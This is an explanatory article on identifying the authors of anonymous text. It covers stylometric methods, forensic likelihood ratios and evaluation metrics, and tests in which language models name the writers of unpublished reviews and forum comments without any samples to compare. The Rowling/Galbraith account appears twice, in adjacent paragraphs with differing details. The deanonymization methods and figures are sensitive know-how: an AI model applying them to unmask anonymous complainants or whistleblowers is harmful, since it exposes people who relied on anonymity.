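# How reliably language models identify the author of short, edited or paraphrased text

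## What it means to attribute a text, and how success is measured

Authorship attribution is the task of naming the writer of a text whose author is unknown or disputed. Scholars have tried it on anonymous plays and political essays, investigators on threatening letters, and social media companies on accounts that may belong to the same person. For most of its history it relied on stylometry, the measurement of writing style, usually by counting words, characters or grammatical patterns. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, can now attribute authorship too, sometimes from a single text. How accurate they appear depends heavily on the exact question and on how the answers are scored.

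### One complaint, three questions

Suppose someone posts an unsigned 150-word complaint about a warehouse company on a public review site. The writer says the night rota changed twice in a week, a loading door has been broken since March, and nobody in the office answers messages. The complaint uses British spelling and two spaces after every full stop, and three of its nine sentences begin with "however".

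The company may ask which of the ten people on the night shift wrote the complaint. If one of them certainly did, this is closed-set attribution, which means choosing from a list that contains the author. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) formally states the usual set-up. The investigator has some known writing by each candidate, scores how well that writing fits the unsigned text, and picks the candidate with the highest score. Because someone always has the highest score, the method will name one of the ten even if a former employee wrote the complaint.

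Allowing the answer "none of these" makes attribution harder. An investigator can pick the best match among ten candidates by comparing their scores for the same text, but rejecting all ten requires a cut-off that works for every text. Raw scores vary with a text's length, topic and genre, so the investigator must adjust them before applying the same cut-off to all texts.

A manager who already suspects one employee, call her Dana, has a different question: did Dana write this? That is authorship verification, a yes-or-no decision about one person. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, point out that it suits investigations in which new suspects turn up, because a verification system can handle people it never met in training. (Forensic linguists often prefer to answer with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect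 wrote the text than if someone else did.)

In open-world attribution, the author could be anyone. A stranger who reads the complaint online, for example, has neither a list of candidates nor a suspect. With no candidates' writing to compare, attribution requires prior knowledge of how people write and what they write about, which language models can supply.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next piece across an enormous collection of text, called the pretraining data, and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) to improve the predictions. The weights retain a good deal of information from this text, though not as a searchable copy. For a prolific writer, that information can include habits of phrasing and favourite subjects. Users direct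 the trained model with a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. A zero-shot prompt includes no worked examples and no samples of the candidate authors' writing.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used this kind of prompt. They gave each model one text and asked for the author's name, the evidence, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The models had no web access and no list of candidate authors. Someone who has never published anything is probably safe from that query, but may be quite exposed to a company with ten candidate names and a folder of old emails.

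### Why one score says little about another

Guessing at random among ten candidates gives the right name 10% of the time. In verification, if Dana wrote half of the test texts, a coin toss is right 50% of the time. In the open world, where there is no list of candidates, random guessing almost never succeeds. A score of 55% would therefore be barely better than chance in verification, respectable with ten candidates, and remarkable in the open world.

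Desai and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on peer reviews that referees had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and which the conference never made public. In an open-world test, with no list of candidates, the model named the right referee for 55% of a sample of 2,000 reviews. The researchers then tested the same model on the same reviews, but gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it to choose from them. Accuracy rose to 76%. Some referees had opted out of the public list, so no method confined to it could have scored above 84%.

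Results differ even more between attribution and verification. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 systems on both tasks, using the same multilingual collection. For attribution, each system ranked 21,808 candidate texts by their similarity to a query. The best system placed a text by the right author in its top five for about 26% of queries. For verification, the best system had an equal error rate of 7.6%, which means that when the cut-off is set to make the two error rates equal, it wrongly accepts 7.6% of different-author pairs and wrongly rejects 7.6% of same-author pairs. The system that ranked best in attribution had an equal error rate of 15.7% in verification, about twice that of the best verifier.

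The number of candidates helps explain the contrast. A verifier that wrongly accepts 7.6% of non-authors would accept roughly 1,650 of them for every query if it checked 21,808 candidates. That error rate might be tolerable when there is one suspect, but it is far too high for searching a pool that large.

Older systems had the same trouble. In *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*, Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022) compared systems built on BERT, an early language model, on five attribution datasets. Systems trained for attribution averaged 77%, compared with 60% for those trained for verification. Extra training on different authors who are easy to confuse closed part of the gap on the dataset where they tried it.

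### Right names, wrong names and no name

A single percentage also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a tool makes. In an example with invented counts, the company tests a tool on 200 old complaints whose authors it has since learned. People on its list of ten wrote half of them, and outsiders wrote the rest. The tool can name one of the ten or abstain by giving no name.

| Who really wrote it | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Total |
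|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Someone on the list | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| An outsider | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The tool gives 60 correct names and correctly declines to name anyone 95 times, so its accuracy is 155 out of 200 (77.5%). Precision is the share of the names given that are right, 60 out of 75 (80%). Recall is the share of findable authors that the tool finds, 60 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of outsiders' complaints that the tool attributes to someone, 5 out of 100. The tool abstains on 125 of the 200 complaints.

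An employee who fears a false accusation should care most about precision and the false positive rate. Accuracy can mislead, since a tool that never named anyone would score 50% on this test. The false positive rate, as defined above, leaves out the ten complaints in the top row where the tool accused the wrong colleague. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) counts wrong guesses about people who have a match in the candidate pool separately from any guess about people who have none. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how probable it was beforehand that someone on the list wrote the text, and it drops when outsiders write most of the complaints.

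Few experiments measure every outcome in the table. Lermen and colleagues gave a web-searching language model the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. All the users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so the researchers knew who they were. The model identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86 (the published counts add up to 337). That gives a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Because every user in the test could be found, the experiment did not measure the false positive rate for people who cannot be found.

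The prompt also affects how often a model abstains. Desai and colleagues told models to "give your best answer even when you are unsure", and Fable 5.2 still named nobody for 6.9% of the documents. Their accuracy figures exclude refusals and invalid replies. A more cautious prompt would presumably have produced fewer names, with a larger share of them correct.

Some scoring rules give partial credit for unanswered questions. One is c@1, which organisers of the long-running PAN competitions in authorship analysis adopted for verification. *Author Identification using Multi-headed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives the score as (c + u × c/n) / n, where n is the number of questions, c the number answered correctly and u the number left unanswered. Each unanswered question therefore earns c/n of a point, where c/n is the share of all questions answered correctly. A system that gets 70 of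 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and leaves 20 unanswered, scores 84%. Answering those 20 by coin toss would lower its expected score to 80%. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) notes that the common F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not reward leaving questions unanswered.

Tyo and colleagues found at least eight measures of success in use across the field and concluded that this was one reason nobody could say which method was best. They recommended averaging accuracy across authors, so that a few prolific writers cannot dominate the result. A percentage score means little unless it is reported with the task, the list of candidate authors and the measure used.

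### How someone writes and what they write about

Two kinds of cue might identify the complainant. Style cues come from how the text is written, including its punctuation, its spelling, the two spaces after each full stop, and its function words (words such as "the", "of" and "however", which carry grammar more than subject matter). Content cues come from what the writer chose to mention, such as the broken door, the night rota and the month of March. In academic writing, a reference to one's own earlier papers is a strong content cue. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) divides features more finely, into lexical, syntactic, semantic, structural and content-specific, but the broader division between style and content matters most when someone rewrites the text. A colleague who retypes the complaint in her own words will lose the double spaces and probably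 the uses of "however", but she can't remove the broken door without changing the complaint itself.

Stylometry has mostly tried to exclude content. If all of Dana's known writing is about warehouses and everyone else's is about football, a program can attribute every text about warehouses to Dana and score well without recognizing Dana's style. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) calls this the content-confound problem. One remedy is to tell a model to disregard topic, as some of the prompts in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) do. Kiefer and colleagues instead built their same-author test pairs from different discussion threads or different stories. It isn't clear that any remedy fully works. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which modelled the styles of 40,000 authors, acknowledges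 that its models may still be using topic as a shortcut, and Miralles-González and colleagues cite work showing that supposedly topic-neutral measures of style vary with topic.

Someone who only wants to name the author has no reason to ignore content. Lermen and colleagues treat content as their main signal. Desai and colleagues let models use everything, then tried to measure how much content contributed. Among 1,559 published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the others. The gap probably overstates how much a self-citation helps, because a detector had labelled about half of all the reviews as AI-generated, and models could hardly ever name the reviewer for those.

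They also ran a more direct test on 34 recent papers about language technology. They gave another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, five keywords on a paper's topic and asked it for two researchers who work on that problem. It named an author of the paper in 12% of cases, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it named an author in 76% of cases. Knowing who works on what therefore doesn't explain the whole result. But an abstract is also a sample of the authors' prose, and a full paper adds content as well as style, so the test can't cleanly separate the effects of content and style.

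A person's style also varies with audience, subject, medium and age, which is why Kiefer and colleagues call the popular phrase "linguistic fingerprint" misleading. Dana's messages to her sister, for example, may be a poor guide to how she writes a complaint.

### Four ways a text becomes weaker evidence

The text may be short. Suppose that "the" makes up 6% of Dana's words and 5% of a colleague's. In 150 words, Dana would use it about nine times and the colleague seven or eight, but chance alone typically shifts such a count by about three. A short text also has less room for revealing facts, although one odd enough fact may be sufficient to identify the writer. Researchers disagree about what counts as short. Huang, Zhang and Cardie use the word only for texts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and would class the complaint as long, whereas Kiefer and colleagues discarded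 everything under 50 words.

Other people may have edited the text, so some of the habits in it may be theirs. A newspaper that prints a complaint will impose its own spelling and punctuation and may cut whole sentences. In 1901 a scholar tried to tell the playwrights John Fletcher and Philip Massinger apart by Fletcher's preference for "'em" over "them", but he used an edition of Massinger in which the editor had changed every "'em" to "them".

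An author may disguise a text through obfuscation, which means changing it to hide who wrote it while keeping its meaning. Unlike editing, which removes personal habits by accident, obfuscation targets them deliberately. The writer can also go beyond obfuscation and omit identifying details, such as the door in the complaint, though this weakens the complaint somewhat. A more malicious option is impersonation, writing so that readers or programs will attribute the text to a particular other person. If Dana is known for her double spaces, for example, an impersonator can type them too.

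A machine may also have rewritten the text, often without anyone intending to hide the author. Foxwell's *Understanding Risks Of Employees' AI-Drafted Complaints*, written for the legal news service Law360, describes employees' growing use of generative AI to draft complaints about misconduct at work. The extent of rewriting varies widely. In one test collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of the words. At the other extreme, the model writes every sentence from a grievance the person provides. Heavy rewriting replaces most cues of style but, if it is faithful, leaves the facts unchanged.

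All of this can happen to the same complaint. Dana could draft it with a chatbot and add a few misspellings to hide who wrote it, and a local newspaper could then print forty words of it with the spelling corrected.

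## How stylometry and forensic linguistics identify writers

Before language models, people tried to identify writers mostly by counting features that writers rarely think about, such as how often they use "of" or "the". Literary scholars and forensic linguists still do this. Their methods require samples of each candidate's writing, and some are simple enough to do by hand.

### The Federalist Papers

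The best-known early success concerns the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the question in a paper, *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963), and a book, *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964).

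Hamilton and Madison wrote similarly: in the essays whose authorship is undisputed, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Vocabulary tied to a subject doesn't distinguish them either, because an essay about the army will use "war" often and an essay about voting won't, regardless of author. Mosteller and Wallace therefore looked for words whose rates stay nearly the same across topics. Most of these were function words, such as "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Pronouns and auxiliary verbs are also function words, but their rates varied with topic enough to make them risky to use. From a pool of 165 words, Mosteller and Wallace chose 30 for the main analysis.

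For each word, they compared how probable its count in a disputed essay would be if Hamilton had written it and if Madison had. In one of their illustrations, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, so a 2,000-word essay should contain it 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it and once if Madison did. If it appears four times, the probability of that count is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison under the Poisson formula, which gives the probability of each possible count of a rare event. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 10 to 1 in Madison's favour.

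What someone should then believe depends on what they believed before:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

A historian who thought Hamilton and Madison equally likely to be the author would now favour Madison by 10 to 1, while one who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1. But if words occur independently of each other, the ratios for different words can be multiplied, and thirty words that are each weak evidence can together outweigh almost any initial opinion.

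The word counts favoured Madison for all 12 essays. The weakest case was No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after corrections, followed by No. 56 at 800 to 1. To the researchers' surprise, the most ordinary words ("to", "by", "on" and a few others) contributed more than rare, distinctive words such as "whilst".

For most of the other essays, the calculation produced odds of hundreds of thousands or millions to one. Mosteller and Wallace advised readers not to take these odds at face value, because the calculation left out what they called "outrageous events", such as an error in their arithmetic or Madison heavily revising essays that Hamilton had drafted. They thought even thousands to one might be a bit extreme. The odds also depended heavily on the assumptions. Writers bunch some words in some essays more than the Poisson formula allows, and a formula that permits bunching changed the odds for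 one essay by a factor of 22,000.

Mosteller and Wallace also showed that a method can look more accurate than it is when tested on the texts used to build it. In a simpler analysis, they chose words and weights using half of the essays of known authorship. Hamilton's and Madison's average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on those essays, but only 4.5 apart on the other half. Words they had suspected of depending on topic lost most of their value. Small editorial changes also affected the odds. The book edition they used lacked an "upon" that appeared in the newspaper version of No. 58, and restoring it cut the odds for Madison from roughly 66 million to one to 4 million to one.

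### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace had to choose between two men. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published Delta, a measure meant for cases with many candidates. The analyst takes the most frequent words in a collection of texts, anywhere from about fifty to a few thousand of them, and works out how often each text uses each word. The next step is to convert each rate f into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds or falls short of the collection's average:

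z = (f − average) / standard deviation

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of the disputed text Q and those of a candidate A, over n words:

Δ(Q, A) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (Stein and Argamon, 2006) shows that the averages cancel in the subtraction, so each term is the difference between two rates divided by the standard deviation.

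Suppose that someone publishes a long unsigned article about the warehouse, and that Dana and a colleague called Marcus are the only candidates. With three words and invented rates per thousand words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Article | Dana | Marcus | Difference in z, Dana | Difference in z, Marcus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 60 | 10 | 55 | 45 | 56 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
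| of | 30 | 5 | 32 | 31 | 29 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

For "the", the article's z-score is (55 − 60)/10 = −0.5 and Dana's is −1.5, a difference of 1.0. Dana's Delta is (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.57, and Marcus's is (0.1 + 0.6 + 2.5)/3 = 1.07, so the method picks Dana. Without z-scores it would have picked Marcus, because his raw differences add up to 9 and Dana's add up to 12. "The" is so common that ordinary variation in its rate would outweigh the much more unusual rate of "but".

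Delta is still widely used. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) applies it to the novel's authorship, and Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, propose variants that show how much each word adds to the distance. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) suggests converting the distances into probabilities, but these add up to 100% across the candidates, so they can't show that the true author is missing from the list. Stein and Argamon add that Delta treats every word as independent, and that analysts should use it only on texts of the same well-defined type.

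### Character sequences and style embeddings

Analysts can also count character n-grams, which are runs of n characters, including spaces and punctuation. These pick up spelling, word endings and punctuation habits, so nobody has to decide in advance which habits matter. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) uses three-character sequences alongside Delta. Character n-grams also pick up the topic, which is a drawback. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, give the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" and "of the" but also in "grief therapy".

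A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network on texts by known authors, adjusting it until texts by the same person get more similar lists than texts by different people. To compare a disputed text with a candidate's writing, the analyst measures how similar their lists are. LUAR, from 2021, is one widely used system. Embeddings can capture patterns that nobody thought to count, but the individual numbers don't correspond to habits that an expert could point out to a jury.

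### The unmasking of Robert Galbraith

Stylometry's most famous modern case involved both word counts and character n-grams. In July 2013 the *Sunday Times* received a tip on Twitter that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel credited to an unknown author, Robert Galbraith. Reporters noticed that Galbraith and Rowling shared an agent and a publisher. The newspaper then commissioned Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, to examine the text.

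In 2013, the Sunday Times received a tip that J.K. Rowling had written The Cuckoo's Calling, a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. The tip came from a friend of the wife of one of Rowling's lawyers. Patrick Juola compared the book with one novel by Rowling and one by each of three British crime writers. He ran separate tests on word lengths, the 100 most common words, pairs of adjacent words, and four-character sequences. Rowling was the closest or second-closest match in every test. When the newspaper asked her, she admitted that she was Galbraith.

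Juola's work made a specific suspicion about Rowling more credible and probably gave the newspaper more confidence in confronting her. Nobody would have run the comparison without the tip, and it could not have picked her out from all the world's novelists. Finding that she was the closest match among four writers would have been weak proof by itself, and the result would have remained a strong hint if she had not confessed.

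### A hundred thousand bloggers

A year earlier, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues had tried to identify bloggers without a tip, from among as many as 100,000 candidates (*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, 2012). Earlier stylometry had managed about 300, according to Narayanan's own account in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). When the program was given three posts, its first guess was right 20% of the time, and its top 20 guesses included the right author 35% of the time. Random guessing would have been right once in 100,000 attempts.

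When the program could abstain and gave a name only in the clearer cases, more than 80% of its names were right, but it found only half as many authors. That comes to 10,000 of the 100,000 bloggers correctly identified, according to an explanation quoted at the time on the technology site Slashdot. For every thousand bloggers, the program would give about 100 right names, fewer than 25 wrong ones, and no name for the rest.

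That might satisfy an attacker looking for any whistleblower on a large platform, but an employer trying to find out who wrote one particular complaint would usually get no answer. Accuracy fell only gradually as the researchers added candidates, which suggested that an even larger pool would not protect people much. However, the program could name only bloggers whose other posts it had.

### The likelihood ratio and the comparison population

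A forensic linguist often starts from the other end, with one disputed text and one suspect. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, describe the likelihood ratio as the endorsed standard for weighing evidence across forensic science, although text analysts took it up later than specialists in DNA and voices. If E is the linguistic evidence, the ratio is

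LR = P(E, if the suspect wrote the text) / P(E, if someone else wrote it)

A likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies the odds that the suspect is the author by 20, so the result depends on what the odds were before anyone examined the language. Suppose that ten night-shift workers, including Dana, were equally likely to have written the complaint. The initial odds on Dana are 1 to 9, and the ratio raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If 200 current and former employees were equally likely to have written it, the same ratio gives odds of 20 to 199, a probability of 9%. Linguists therefore try to report only the ratio and leave a judge or jury to combine it with the other evidence.

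The bottom half of the fraction depends on who "someone else" might be. British spelling in both the complaint and Dana's emails would look like strong evidence if the other possible writers were American, but would be worth almost nothing if they were the rest of a British night shift. The linguist needs a relevant comparison population, meaning people who might plausibly have written the text, ideally writing in a similar setting. Such writing can be hard to find, as with genuine threatening letters, and Barlow and colleagues note that nobody has established how close a match is close enough. The expert has to choose, and opposing experts can dispute the choice.

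Most programs produce a similarity score, which analysts have to convert into a likelihood ratio. They usually do this through calibration, in which they run the program on many pairs of texts whose authors are known, then fit a formula that converts scores into ratios consistent with the results. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) did this for six methods, three of them based on neural networks, on emails, text messages and tweets.

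Researchers check the likelihood ratios (LR) with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost. The penalty is log₂(1 + 1/LR) for a pair of texts by the same author and log₂(1 + LR) for a pair by different authors. The score is the average penalty, with the two kinds of pair weighted equally. For two texts by the same person, a ratio of 100 gives a penalty of about 0.01, while a ratio of 1/100 gives 6.7. A method that always gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, is useless and scores 1. A method whose ratio often strongly favours the wrong answer scores much higher, which is worse.

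### Verification from grammar

Andrea Nini, a forensic linguist at the University of Manchester, and several colleagues developed a verification method called LambdaG that works from grammar. To test whether Dana wrote the complaint, an analyst would:

1. Replace words that carry subject matter with labels, in the complaint, in Dana's known writing and in the comparison texts. "The broken door" becomes "the ADJECTIVE NOUN".
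2. Build a small statistical model from Dana's sentences that predicts each word, label or punctuation mark from up to nine that precede it.
3. Build 100 more models in the same way, each from a random sample of other people's sentences, with as many sentences as Dana's sample has.
4. Go through the complaint item by item, dividing the item's probability under Dana's model by its probability under each comparison model. Take the logarithm of each result, average over the 100 models, and add up the averages for the whole text.
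5. Calibrate the total into a likelihood ratio, using pairs of texts with known authors.

A sequence raises the total if Dana uses it often and other people rarely do, but barely changes it if everybody uses it. Because the total is a sum, the analyst can highlight the passages that contributed most. These can be very ordinary. One sequence that helped identify a writer was "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb.

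Step 5, calibration, is essential. On academic papers, the raw totals had a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 18, so treating them as real likelihood ratios would have been badly misleading. Calibration reduced this to 0.89, which is still only slightly better than no information. On chat logs, it reduced the reading from 2.0 to 0.25. Barlow and colleagues tried to remove the need for separate calibration data by correcting the scores for length and repetition. Their better correction beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests across fifteen collections of text, but it still needs the comparison population.

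### Error rates across topics and genres

Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG and seven rival methods on twelve collections of English text. In each, half of the test cases paired texts by the same author and half paired texts by different authors. LambdaG was the most accurate method on seven of the twelve. Its error rates for six of the collections, calculated from the published counts, varied widely:

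| Type of text | Average length of disputed text, in tokens | Different authors wrongly accepted | Same author wrongly rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat logs | 754 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Work emails | 882 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Question-and-answer posts | 2,114 | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Academic papers | 2,492 | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| Hotel and restaurant reviews | 167 | 25.4% | 21.7% |
| News articles | 942 | 24.2% | 34.8% |

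LambdaG's poor results on the reviews are partly explained by their short length, but it also did far worse on the academic papers than on chat, even though the papers are the longest texts here. Nini and colleagues attribute this to academic prose leaving writers less room to vary. The email figures come from only 96 test cases, so a few different results would have changed them noticeably.

A method that relies on content can become much less accurate when the topic changes. LUAR, an embedding system, was right on 81% of the news articles when the researchers left the content words in, ten points better than LambdaG, which uses masked text. On the question-and-answer posts, which the researchers had chosen so that the topics differed, LUAR fell to 61% while LambdaG reached 87%. The most likely reason is that journalists tend to cover the same subjects, so LUAR could partly identify them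 by topic. But the two collections also differ in other ways, including how much training data they offered. Masking the content doesn't guarantee high accuracy either, since the "impostors" method, which also uses masked text, was right on only 69% of the same posts.

The impostors method checks whether the disputed text stays closer to the suspect's writing than to texts by other people, the impostors, as the program repeatedly varies which features it compares. It depends heavily on impostors of the right genre. In a 2021 study by Oren Halvani, which Nini and colleagues summarize, it verified the authorship of chat logs with 92% accuracy when the impostors were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, close to chance, when they were business emails or academic articles. LambdaG was less sensitive to genre, losing 27 percentage points when the researchers used academic papers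 as the comparison population for chat logs, a mismatch that no careful analyst would choose.

In all of those tests, the known and disputed writing belonged to the same genre. In real cases they may not, as when police have a suspect's work emails and an anonymous threat. Entrants in the 2022 PAN competition had to verify authorship across different types of writing, such as essays and emails. The organisers reported that a naive method that compared character n-grams beat every submitted system.

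A method that wins one competition doesn't reliably do well on other texts. AdHominem, a neural network that won PAN's verification task in 2020, never scored above 68% on any of Nini and colleagues' twelve collections and was often near 50%. Nini and colleagues could retrain it on only small amounts of text, which may have lowered its scores, but an investigator with one suspect's emails would have the same problem.

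### Does everyone have an idiolect?

An idiolect is one person's own version of a language. Linguists agree that people's language habits differ, but disagree about whether each person's habits are unique and whether they are stable enough to identify the person in any setting.

Nini and colleagues call grammar a behavioural biometric, like gait or typing rhythm, and argue that it is unique to each person because of how memory works. People store word sequences that they use often as ready-made units, much as they automate the movements of handwriting. Since no two people have read, heard and written the same things, each should have a different stock of units. For instance, one academic habitually writes "it is known that" and another "it is well established that".

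The best evidence that word sequences can be personal is that distinctive ones appear within one or two thousand words, even after the program has hidden the topic. The method also beat chance on chat logs when the comparison population was academics. This suggests that the comparison population may do little more than filter out phrases that nearly everyone uses, and that most of what remains may be personal. The Federalist study offers some evidence that a writer's habits are stable, since Hamilton's and Madison's word habits held up across different subjects and a quarter of a century.

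Kiefer and colleagues reject the phrase "linguistic fingerprint" because writers' habits shift so easily. In the 1960s the clergyman A. Q. Morton used a computer to argue that six different people had written the New Testament letters attributed to St Paul. When critics applied his method to James Joyce, the results implied that five people had written *Ulysses* and that none of them had written *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. Morton's method may have been poor, but Joyce did change his style from chapter to chapter, and a method that assumes each writer has a consistent style will attribute such changes to different people.

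Pairwise tests can't settle whether each person's writing style is unique. Even on chat logs, where LambdaG did best, it would wrongly match about 45 of every thousand strangers to the suspect. A better method might distinguish those 45 from the suspect, but nobody has shown this for a population of any size. Investigators often don't need uniqueness. To identify Dana as the complainant, they need her habits to differ from those of nine colleagues and to stay much the same when she moves from work emails to a public review site. The second condition is more doubtful, because the tested methods do worst when the genre changes.

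## How a language model names a writer from memory

The methods described so far compare an unsigned text with samples of each candidate's writing. A language model can sometimes identify the author without these samples, because its training data includes much of what people publish online. A user can paste in a text, ask who wrote it, and get a name, with no list of candidates and no web search.

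### From a text to a name

The main evidence comes from the zero-shot tests that Desai and colleagues published in November 2026. Their prompt asked for the writer's name, or for a username if the text was a Reddit comment. In one test, they removed the reviewer's name from a signed *Nature Sustainability* peer review, and Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Caspar Kaiser, with a stated confidence of 27%.

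The model listed three deciding clues. The reviewer used the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher", made a specialist point about the Easterlin paradox (the finding that people don't report becoming happier as their country grows richer over the long run), and combined British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. According to its explanation, the Easterlin point narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of them.

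A language model may learn to associate a writer's name with certain subjects, opinions and turns of phrase. In the pretraining data, the name often appears close to the writer's articles and posts, and to other people's discussions of them. A new text with enough of the same features can then make the model more likely to produce that name. This is an inference from how the models behave, since outsiders can't inspect the training data of the leading commercial ones.

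A username may not reveal who someone is. If Dana discusses warehouse work on Reddit under a pseudonym, a model might match the complaint to her account, but somebody would still have to work out that the account is hers.

### Remembering a passage or recognizing its writer

A model can also name an author because the passage itself was in its training data with the author's name attached. Early experiments mostly couldn't distinguish this from recognizing a writer.

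Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, tested Llama-3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, on sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 English novels by 27 authors. The novels date from 1839 to 1937. In the prompt, they told the model that it had seen the passage in training, gave it two worked examples and required a guess, but did not include a list of authors. The model named the right author for 33% of the sentences, including 88% of those by Charles Dickens but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist whom few people read now. It was right more often for authors with longer Wikipedia pages, with a correlation of 0.65. Flan-T5 XL, a model from another family, named the right author for only one sentence.

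Hicke and Mimno interpreted the 33% as memorization, because they thought it unlikely that such a model had learned each author's style. Their prompt couldn't test that assumption, but another of their experiments shows that short passages contain some signs of the author that aren't specific to one book. They trained both models on sentences from two novels by each author, then tested them on a third, held-out novel. With 27 authors to choose from, accuracy was roughly 24%, about 6.5 times chance. After training, Llama's accuracy across all the test sentences rose to 62% on Corelli but fell to 44% on Dickens, perhaps because the training overwrote some of what it had memorized.

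Newer models also did poorly on quotations. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to name the person behind each of a series of isolated quotes. On a set of 7,964 quotes by 2,968 people, even GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right only 25% to 27% of the time. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning in nearly all the models, which may have lowered the scores. Accuracy rose with an author's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the name. But when the researchers compared groups of equally famous authors, the models still did better with White authors, especially White men. How often a name appears online therefore only partly indicates what a model has learned about the person.

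### Texts the models had not seen

To test whether models recognize writers and not just passages, Desai and colleagues assembled 18,677 texts that had never been public or were too new for the models to have memorized.

Most of the texts were the 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 referees wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had been a programme co-chair of the conference and had ethics approval to study the reviews. He ran the experiments on them himself, so his co-authors never saw them. Six researchers, including four of the study's co-authors, contributed another 398 confidential reviews that they had written for 26 conferences and workshops.

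The remaining texts were public but recent: 1,559 signed peer reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers about language technology, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. All of them appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5 can't have trained on them. This is slightly less certain for Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic gives its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as June 2026, but such dates generally cover only pretraining, not the training that follows. The confidential reviews avoid this problem because nobody had ever published who wrote them.

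The researchers removed bylines, acknowledgements and reviewers' names, and discarded Reddit comments that contained the user's own name. They kept citations, including those to the writer's own work. The table shows how often each model named the right person.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
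| Other confidential reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Papers | 90 | 57.3% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Published reviews | 789 | 39.3% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 24.1% | 9.9% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

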